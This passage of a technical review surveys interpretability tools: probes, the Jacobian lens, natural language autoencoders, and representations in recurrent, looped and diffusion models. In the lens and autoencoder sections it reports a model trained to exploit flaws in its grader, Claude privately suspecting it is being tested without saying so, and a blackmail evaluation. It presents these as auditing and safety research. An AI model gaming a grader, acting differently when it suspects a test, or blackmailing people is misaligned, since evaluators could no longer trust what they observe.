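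Steering OLMo by pushing its activations along the probe's direction for changes between characters raised or lowered the share of such events as intended, but only with strong edits that somewhat reduced the quality of the text. The same kind of edit didn't control Gemma's stories, even though Gemma had the highest probe scores of the four models.

### What the wording gives away

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures. Garg reanalysed that work, along with well-known probing studies of truth and of users' characteristics. For each, Garg computed a floor, which is the score a predictor gets from the wording of the input alone. The predictor uses counts of two- to four-letter sequences in the name for places, and short runs of letters or words for statements and conversations. Scores for places are $R^2$, and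 the others are accuracies.

| What the probe reads | Floor from the wording | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, places worldwide | 0.61 | 63–77% of the headroom |
| Coordinates, places in the US | 0.46 | 63–77% of the headroom |
| Coordinates, places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 (7B model), 0.36 (70B model) |
| Truth: trained on number comparisons, tested on translations | 0.49 | 0.97 |
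| Truth: trained on statements about cities, tested on negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96–0.99 |
| User's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The letters in a place name predict its position surprisingly well, presumably because spelling varies by region. Llama-2's activations improve this prediction a lot for places across the world and in the US. They add nothing measurable for New York City, because names there often contain a borough or a number. The 7B model's probe does worse there than the letters alone.

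Llama-2's results look weaker against a different baseline, even at world scale. Barenholtz's fixed vectors for Wikipedia entries, which are a simple summary of word use in a large body of text, came fairly close to Llama-2's scores on the same items. Relative to that baseline, the activations close only about half of the remaining gap to a perfect score for coordinates, and about a tenth of it for year of death. Llama-2 clearly has knowledge from its training that isn't in the letters of the names, but the evidence that it organises this knowledge into something more than word statistics is moderate for places and weak for dates.

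The evidence on truth is stronger. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found a linear direction that separates true statements from false ones. Their probes' success within a set of number comparisons proves little, because the wording alone predicts the labels with 97% to 99% accuracy. But when probes trained on number comparisons are tested on translations of Spanish words, they still reach 97% accuracy, while predictions from wording alone fall to chance. The probes therefore read something that applies across subjects, which may be truth itself or something that usually goes with it, such as how plausible a statement is.

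The result for users matters because developers might want to monitor what a model infers about the person it is talking to. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) probed Llama-2-Chat on conversations in which a language model played users with particular characteristics. The simulated users revealed these characteristics so plainly that a classifier of word sequences did about as well as the probes. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations from Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Garg points out that we can't tell from the published scores whether the model represents its users. Testing that would require conversations in which the model has to infer the characteristic from indirect evidence.

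### An answer that the later layers can't use yet

Anyone can check the outcome of a short computer program by running it. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 24,300 small Python programs with single-digit answers to find where in a network the answer appears. The researchers applied two tests to the vector at the last position of the prompt after each layer. The first was a linear probe, and they called an answer "available" if the probe could decode it.

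For the second test, they ran the same model on a prompt that contained the question but not the program. They replaced the vector at the last position with the one from the original run, then ran the remaining layers. If the model output the right digit, the vector held the answer in a form those layers could use. If the probe could also read the answer from that vector, they called the answer "ready".

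In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, answers became ready an average of 10.7 layers after they became available, or about 38% of the model's depth. Across sixteen models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth. A probe choosing among ten digits will sometimes be right by luck in an early layer, which would exaggerate the gap, but the main findings held when Chen and colleagues required the probe to be right in two or three layers in a row.

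The second test is stricter than its name suggests, because it measures how far the last position's vector is sufficient by itself. Later layers can attend to the program at earlier positions in the original run, but not in the second run. An answer that fails the test may therefore still be usable in combination with the rest of the cut.

Measuring readiness helps to explain different kinds of mistake. When programs had three nested function calls instead of one, the share that Qwen answered correctly after reaching readiness fell from 61% to 2.5%. The probe could read the answer at about the same depth as before, but the share of answers that ever became ready fell from about 79% to 40%. With longer arithmetic, the answer often became ready, but later layers then changed it. Blending the earlier vector back in at a later layer corrected 48% of mistakes of this second kind across all the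 types of program.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) report a more striking gap between what a probe reads and what a model answers. They asked models causal questions whose premises contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. In models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a linear probe recovered the answer that follows from the premises at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 53% of the time, and larger models did no better.

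Ding and Zhang think the models encode the right causal direction but fail to express it. The gap is real, but it is less clear how much reasoning the probe's success requires. The probe scored 96.9% on a model with half a billion parameters, which suggests that the answer can be found from the prompt's wording with little reasoning. But Ding and Zhang also ran controls with matched wording, and they conclude that visible cue words don't explain the whole pattern.

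They also tested whether the models use the direction they had found. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing it after layer 27 eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's predictions for paired questions with opposite answers. But they had chosen the direction to capture the largest differences between such pairs, so removing it was bound to make the pairs more alike. Changing only the value along that direction had no detectable effect on the answers. Copying in the entire vector from a matched common-sense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers, but layer 27 is at the end of a 28-layer model. At that depth, the last position's vector almost completely determines the answer, so replacing it largely replaces one question's answer with another's. The experiments don't show whether the model ever uses the encoded premise to choose its answer.

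### Translating activations into words: the Jacobian lens

A probe can find only what a researcher has labeled. The Jacobian lens needs no labels because it ranks the words in the model's vocabulary by how strongly an activation promotes them. Researchers at Anthropic introduce it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and apply it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

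Suppose we make a small change to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ after layer $\ell$ at position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final stream at that position and at later ones. For small changes the shift is a linear function of the change, and the matrix that describes it is called the Jacobian. The researchers average this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

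$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; s\ge t}{\mathrm{average}}\;\frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},$$

where $h_{L,s}$ is the stream after the last layer at position $s$.

To read an activation, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's normal final step, in which $W_U$ turns the stream into a score for each word:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

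The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to mention a concept from whatever the activation happens to do in one prompt.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and treats a middle layer's activation as if it were the final one. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the second is the score for "spider", and the later layers, on average, add the first number to the second. The logit lens reads the activation $(5, 0)$ as a score of 0 for "spider". The Jacobian lens first converts it to $(5, 5)$ and gives a score of 5. The two methods agree near the end of the network. A third method, the tuned lens, uses a map trained for each layer to match the model's output. On problems with intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out, it tends to show the answer instead of those steps.

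One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the lens at the middle layers. To find out whether Claude was using it, the researchers exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations. If $V$ holds the lens vectors for the two words and $V^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse, then $c = V^{+}h$ gives the two amounts, and the edit is

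$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions of this kind, the swap put the expected new answer first in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This is hard to explain if the vector for "spider" contained a trace of "eight" and the swap changed the answer directly.

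The researchers also built probes for the unspoken concept without using the lens, and split each probe's direction into a part made of at most 25 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they held the lens part at its normal values. Most of what a probe detects about a concept may therefore have little to do with how the model reasons with it.

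### What the lens misses

Some of the states a model uses don't appear in the lens. Claude can continue a passage with lines of about 46 characters and break the lines in the right place, so it must keep track of their length. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When Claude was asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at twenty positions, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. A search with the lens during ordinary writing would wrongly suggest that the model had no record of line length.

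A similar experiment used passages in Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When the researchers swapped it for "French", Claude changed its answer about the passage's language, and the author it named for that language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Claude still continued the passage in Spanish. The researchers take this as evidence that routine writing doesn't depend on the concepts in the lens. It is weaker evidence than the line-length result, because they edited only the token positions of the question, so Claude could still attend to the unedited Spanish text when continuing the passage.

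The lens gives meaningless words in roughly the first third of the network. Either those layers don't hold concepts in a form the model could put into words, or the lens can't decode them. A separate test that didn't use the lens suggests that something changes at that depth. The researchers replaced the name of a country in a sentence with a weighted mixture of two countries' starting vectors. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly as the weights changed. From about 38% of the way through the network, they settled close to those for one country or the other. This result doesn't rule out earlier concepts that the lens misses.

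The lens also has gaps because each of its vectors stands for a single token, and many concepts need several. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the lens an imperfect approximation that may not help with any given investigation, but notes that almost no existing method can be counted on to do so. The review suggests that the lens and its successors could become a standard tool for auditors with further development, and they are easier to build than sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders.

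The lens has already been useful in safety tests. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in it when Claude was in an artificial scenario, and removing the corresponding representations could bring out harmful behaviour that Claude hadn't otherwise shown. This is better evidence than the words alone, because it shows that Claude's behaviour depended on those representations.

### Natural language autoencoders

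A list of words can't easily express who did what to whom. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce sentences instead. Both of the autoencoder's networks start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ in place of one token's starting vector and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average error

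$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructed activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

This objective doesn't require readable sentences, and early attempts sometimes ended in garbled text that the reconstructor could still decode. So before full training, the team trained both networks on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model might be thinking about at the end of a passage. After this stage the reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and full training raised that to 60–80%. To check for hidden codes, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly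 worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. The team therefore suspected bad training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language.

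The reconstructor also makes it possible to edit an activation by editing a sentence. In one experiment, the system prompt stated that even numbers earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the activation at the end of the reward statement, changed "reward" to "penalty", and reconstructed activations from both versions. They added the difference to the model's real activation at that position. Odd answers became more common than after a random edit of the same kind. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it seems to have changed the encoded situation, and later layers then computed the consequence.

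A similar edit to a planned rhyme, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the plan.

### Does the reader add knowledge of its own?

The descriptions contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims also damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too unreliable to check any single claim. These tests cover only claims that a person can check against the text, which excludes claims about what the model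 suspects.

A linear probe or the Jacobian lens can do little more than reweight what is in an activation. The verbalizer is a full language model, so given a faint hint of Korean history, it could supply the name of a chronicle from its own training. It could fill in motives and beliefs the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe this as the most worrying possibility.

One of their experiments shows why it is hard to exclude the possibility that a description draws on the verbalizer's own knowledge. They studied a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that grades its answers. The model's training data included invented documents about a University of Oxford study of those flaws. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, even though its own training data contained none of the documents. But the verbalizer began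 as a copy of the altered model and had the same knowledge in its weights, so the name could have come from either the activation or the verbalizer.

Whether the descriptions came from the activations or from the verbalizer's own knowledge matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the model represented at that moment. It hardly matters to an auditor, because either source exposes the problem, and automated auditors with access to the descriptions found the cause more often. There is some evidence that the activations contributed. Descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer mentioned specific flaws but not the general idea of exploiting the grader, which a verbalizer relying only on its own knowledge should have produced at either layer. A more direct test would start the verbalizer from a model that had not been trained on the invented documents.

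Researchers can check whether readings change as they should even when no one can know the correct reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Opus 4.6's suspicion that it is being tested. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each reply. On ten of sixteen evaluations, more than 5% of replies had a description that mentioned being tested, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, two were flagged, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged, and steering the model towards or away from the idea of being tested moved the rate in the expected direction.

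These checks support comparisons between sets of conversations, but they don't make the rate a measure of how strongly the model suspects a test. On an evaluation that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 wrote down its suspicion more often than the descriptions revealed it. Even descriptions taken right beside the written suspicion didn't mention it.

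## Comparisons of transformers, recurrent models and diffusion models

Most of the evidence so far comes from transformers. A recurrent or diffusion model may represent the same facts in a different place or form. Comparing models can reveal such differences, but published models usually differ in size, data and training as well as architecture, so the cause is often unclear.

### Networks trained on the same task

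*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (Trainin, Abend and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training one 12-layer transformer design, with nearly everything else kept the same. The task is to find a path through a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a centre. The autoregressive version writes the path one node at a time, starting at the centre. The diffusion version starts with the whole path masked, can fill in the nodes in any order, and lets all positions attend to one another.

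The first step is hard because choosing the right arm requires tracing it back from the goal. The diffusion model avoided this by filling in the path from the goal to the centre, which leaves only one option at each step. As the graphs grew, the autoregressive model needed far more training examples. Its activations for the nodes clustered by distance from the centre, while the diffusion model's clustered this way only weakly and kept more information about each node's name.

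The direction in which the two versions write the path seems to explain why they needed different numbers of training examples. They needed similar numbers when both wrote the path backwards or both predicted only the first step. The evidence about representations is weaker because clustering shows only the properties that account for much of the variation in activations. A probe might still decode distance from the diffusion model.

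Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on Othello and lattice problems: two older recurrent networks, two versions of Mamba and a transformer. They tested how similarly each network treats inputs that lead to the same state, and the transformer consistently did worst. The other four have a fixed-size memory, which may encourage them to merge histories that lead to the same state, though that is only one possible explanation. Even the recurrent models didn't rely on the board in new Othello tasks.

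Similar features in two models can also be hard to interpret. Yuan and Søgaard found similar features in seven Othello models, all of them transformers. In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to split the residual streams of Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m, a small transformer, into features. They matched each Mamba feature with the Pythia feature that fires on the most similar set of tokens, and report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly.

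Nagaraj and colleagues scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which either fires, and they counted a score above 0.35 as a strong match. They chose this threshold after seeing the scores, and no pair scored above 0.412. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens would score 0.33, but the researchers left measuring the chance level to future work. The result therefore doesn't establish that the models share nearly all their features. The comparison also leaves out Mamba's recurrent state.

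### Reading Mamba's stream and state

Wang and Reid read both the residual stream and the recurrent state in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and two versions of Mamba-3, with 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters. For comparison they used Pythia-2.8B and Nemotron-3.5, a larger hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers. Their tool was the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words through its average effect on the final residual stream. They fitted one lens, $J^h$, to the stream $h$ and another, $J^s$, to the state $s$. Both lenses produce vectors in the same space, so a joint reading can add them after scaling each to length one:

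$$r = \frac{J^h h}{\lVert J^h h\rVert} + \frac{J^s s}{\lVert J^s s\rVert}.$$

The test prompts require an intermediate concept that the model doesn't have to write down. For example, the next word after "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with" is "Canada", and the intermediate concept is Seattle. The score depends on the concept's best rank at any layer. It is 1 if the concept always ranks first, about 0.5 if it always ranks tenth, and 0 if it never reaches the top 100. Mamba-2 had the following scores.

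| Task | Stream | Stream plus scrambled state | State | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.515 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.350 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Two-step facts | 0.475 | 0.431 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.312 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.117 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.092 | 0.101 | 0.114 |

The scrambled state is a control in which the researchers shuffled the state's entries before reading it. On poetry, it gives nearly the same score as the real state, so the apparent gain there means little. On most other tasks, the real state adds far more than the scrambled one.

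An unscaled sum of the two readings beat the stream alone on all six tasks in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, and on five in both versions of Mamba-3. A researcher who read only the stream of these models would miss many concepts. Pythia's stream alone scored 0.736 on order of operations, so a transformer may keep in its stream some of what Mamba-2 keeps in its state. But this compares only one model of each kind, and their skills differ.

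The state can also preserve a concept that disappears from the stream. In one layer of Mamba-2, Seattle ranked first in the state from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the stream, it fell out of the top 100 at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place at the end. But when a question required the month whose birthstone is the emerald, May appeared in the stream near the end and never in the state's top 100. Mamba-2 still answered correctly.

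In a more systematic test, the models read lists of 80 words. Late in the list, an average of 7.5 earlier words appeared among the state lens's top five predictions in at least one layer of Mamba-1, and 6.7 in Mamba-2. The average for the stream lens in Pythia was 2.1. This difference doesn't show that Mamba has a better memory, because Pythia can still attend to the earlier words and so gains little from copying them into the stream at the latest position.

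The same problem affects Nemotron. Adding the state to the stream improved its scores on four of the six tasks. But Wang and Reid call this readout incomplete because it leaves out the attention layers' key-value cache, which may hold concepts that the stream and the state lack.

### Editing the stream, the state or both

Wang and Reid then tried to replace one concept with another. If $a$ and $b$ are lens directions of length one for the old and new concepts, their main edit is

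$$x' = x + |x\cdot a|\,(b-a),$$

where $x$ is either the stream or the state. This always pushes towards the new concept. The usual method exchanges the amounts of the two concepts, which pushes away from the new one if the activation already contains more of it than of the old one.

The edits covered every token of the prompt, in the middle half of the layers. In the naming task, the model names a member of a category, such as a country. An edit from Canada to Brazil succeeds if "Brazil" becomes one of the five most likely next words. In the two-step task, the model has to use the new concept to answer a question.

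| Model | Naming: stream | Naming: state | Naming: both | Two-step: stream | Two-step: state | Two-step: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 93% | 65% | 96% | 5 of 90 | 1 | 4 |
| Mamba-2 | 87% | 77% | 99% | 12 of 90 | 2 | 6 |
| Mamba-3 | 98% | 91% | 93% | 0 of 90 | 16 | 0 |
| Nemotron | 97% | 79% | 100% | 16 of 90 | 5 | 1 |

Editing the state alone can clearly change what a model outputs next. Edits of the same size in random directions almost never did. But the two-step results are poor, and the Mamba models gave the requested answer in one of 90 trials even without an edit. The edited model often outputs the new concept itself. For example, if an edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question is about a first name, the model may answer "Newton" instead of "Isaac".

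In Mamba-3, editing the state alone succeeded 16 times, but editing the state and stream together never succeeded. The stream edit alone also never succeeded, so it probably pushes the new concept's name directly into the output. The interference depends on the kind of edit. With an earlier version that uses $x\cdot a$ instead of its absolute value, state edits succeeded 12 times and joint edits 14 times.

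Mamba-2 shows the largest gap between what a lens can decode and what the model appears to use. Its state lens beat its stream lens on every task, but editing the state produced the requested answer only twice in 90 trials, compared with once without edits. Removing up to ten concept directions from the state at each edited layer changed none of the 37 initially correct answers. Mamba-2 may still use its state, since the stream may hold copies of the same concepts, but there is little evidence that it reasons with the concepts the state lens finds.

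### Two simulators of the same games

A recurrent state is easy to overlook because it lies outside the residual stream. The small grid in the middle of a U-Net is easy to find, but information can bypass it. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) compared IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and uses a 10-layer transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND generates frames with a diffusion U-Net.

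Zhang trained probes to predict the state of the game from 10,000 frames, taking the true values from the Atari's memory. These are the best $R^2$ scores for linear probes at any layer on Breakout:

| | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

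The results for the paddle and the game score are not informative about the networks, because a linear probe can read both from the pixels. The ball is a better test, but the comparison with pixels is still doubtful. A weighted sum of pixels could in principle locate a small ball on a plain background, so a score far below zero suggests that the pixel probe overfitted. Probes on untrained networks also scored below −1.

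In IRIS, a probe can read the ball's horizontal position almost as well before the transformer as after it. The probe scores 0.83 on the component that turns frames into tokens, and the transformer adds only 0.02. The transformer's main contribution may be predicting motion, which a probe on single frames can't show.

In DIAMOND, the score for horizontal position is negative in the early stages, rises to 0.81 in the small middle grid and then falls again. In one late stage a linear probe scored −0.27 and a nonlinear one 0.91, so that stage still encodes the position, but not linearly. Zhang suggests that skip connections carry fine detail around the middle, leaving only the middle grid to represent the game more abstractly. This is plausible but untested. The larger grids on either side may instead be harder for a linear probe to fit, and the same late stage scored 0.95 on Pong.

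A probe of the middle grid can miss information that the skip connections carry around it. DIAMOND may therefore represent the ball's vertical position more precisely than the score of 0.57 suggests. A fairer test would probe the middle grid and the skip connections together.

Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations after layer 5 along the probes' directions. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with a correlation of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations. This is weak evidence, because larger shifts in almost any direction would change the predictions more. A stronger test would check whether the ball moves to the intended place in the predicted frame. Zhang reports no activation shifts for DIAMOND, so the comparison doesn't show whether both networks use the information that probes can read from them.

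### Models that repeat their layers

Some transformers run the same layers several times before producing a word. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied two of them, Ouro and Huginn. Ouro runs 48 layers four times, and its training requires a prediction at the end of every loop. Huginn repeats a block of four layers, 16 times in these experiments, and receives the encoded prompt again each time. The control was Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 separate layers.

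Ouro settles on an answer later when the question is harder. When it is asked for the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, Paris appears by the end of the first loop. When it is asked for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, only words such as "boots" and "footwear" appear in the first loop, and Italy appears in the second. The answer to 47 + 38 doesn't settle in the middle layers until the fourth loop.

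Ouro seems to rebuild its concepts in each loop. The concept of Italy can be read from the middle of both the second and third loops, but a lens fitted from one loop to the other doesn't carry it across. Wang and Reid think each loop turns its results into a form close to words, which the next loop encodes again.

Their edits support this. They swapped an intermediate concept and checked whether the answer changed to match. Editing loops 2 to 4 together worked in 38% of trials, while editing loop 2, 3 or 4 alone worked in 21%, 29% and 25% respectively. After an unsuccessful edit to loop 2, the new answer typically reached rank 7 by the end of that loop, then fell to rank 44 as the original returned to first place. Othello-GPT restored edited discs in much the same way. Unsuccessful edits to loop 4 instead failed because the original answer was already firmly in first place by then.

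Removing a single concept direction in loop 2 left all 42 initially correct answers unchanged, but removing ten directions at each edited position left only six correct. The later loops could rebuild one missing concept but not most of what the lens reads.

In Huginn, a concept can stay readable through many repetitions. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" appears by the second or third repetition and remains until the last. But the model isn't storing it. Stopping the input of the encoded prompt made an answer that had ranked around 11th fall to 2,749th within one repetition, and then to chance. Switching to the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word changed the final answer to match in all 30 tests, even when the switch came after 12 of the 16 repetitions. This second test is more convincing because it uses inputs the model would normally receive.

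A cut between two repetitions of Huginn must therefore include the encoded prompt as well as the current state. The lens also reads Huginn's activations reliably only within about two repetitions of the point it was fitted to predict. With too few lenses, concepts seemed to build up gradually over the repetitions, but this pattern disappeared once the researchers fitted a lens for every repetition.

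Ouro and Huginn differ in their training, their size and whether they receive the prompt again, so differences in their results can't be attributed to one design choice. For example, in 31% of trials Ouro named a concept that researchers had inserted into its activations, while Huginn and Qwen never did. Wang and Reid linked this to Ouro's training at every loop. But in their Mamba study, Nemotron, which has no loops, named 93 of 99 concepts inserted into its recurrent state.

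### Reasoning without text

Coconut and CODI are methods for training a language model to reason without writing out its steps. The model feeds its final activation back in as the next input several times before it answers. Earlier researchers decoded intermediate results from these "latent thoughts" and treated these results as evidence of how the models reason.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested this with versions of GPT-2. Their main control had the same training schedule as Coconut but replaced the fed-back activations with fixed learned tokens. On a task of following links in a graph, Coconut gradually concentrated probability on nodes that lead to the target, which looks like a search, but the control did the same. On arithmetic, intermediate results could be decoded from the control more often than from CODI.

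Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy.

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

The patterns in the graph task are therefore weak evidence of how the models get their answers. The thoughts aren't a cut, because the answer can attend directly to the prompt. On arithmetic the thoughts matter much more, although some of the drop may come from giving the models an unfamiliar kind of input. A second test avoids this confound by running a model on a different arithmetic problem with all the thoughts from the original problem inserted. In Coconut and CODI, this moved the output back towards the original answer more than restoring the prompt's activations did.

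### Denoising steps in image generators

An image diffusion model also repeats its computation, but each step works on a less noisy version of the picture. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) probed Stable Diffusion v1 as it produced images in 15 steps. Linear probes on its attention layers predicted which pixels of the finished image would belong to the main object and how far away each part of the scene would appear. The labels came from other vision models applied to the finished images.

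The object's outline appeared by step 2 and the layout of a room by step 5, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. The overlap between the predicted and actual object was 0.84 by step 5 (1 is perfect) and rose only to 0.85 by step 15. Probes on an untrained copy reached at most 0.30. Probes on the separate network that converts the model's compressed image into pixels scored 0.15 at step 5, so the object wasn't easy to read from the noisy picture.

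These results show when the layout becomes easy to decode, not when it is determined. The sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, so that noise and the prompt determine the final image. A powerful enough decoder could in principle predict the layout before the first step.

Chen and colleagues also edited the layout by moving the object's outline 90 to 120 pixels in each direction and adjusting the activations until the probe's output matched the new position. After edits during the first five steps, the overlap between the object and its intended position was 0.69 in the new image, compared with 0.46 in the original. For depth, editing the first three steps was enough.

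Continuing the edits beyond step 5 added almost nothing, and edits made only in later steps couldn't effectively move the object, even though the probes worked best there. By then the partly denoised picture contains the layout, and that picture passes to the next step regardless of what the network's activations held. Similarly, the board is easy to decode from Othello-GPT's last layers, but edits there come too late to work.

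Layout appears early in newer models too. *CAST* (2026) measured how well a model's running guess at the finished image matched the prompt. Improvement slowed after about 11% of denoising in SD3.5-Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev, and by then the guesses already showed the main layout. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that after about 20% of the steps, a model's internal activations show where objects are. For video, *DiffusionBrowser* (2025) decoded depth and surface orientation between 4% and 20% of the way through denoising, and found that coarse geometry appears before detail. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because models can remove different amounts of noise at each step.
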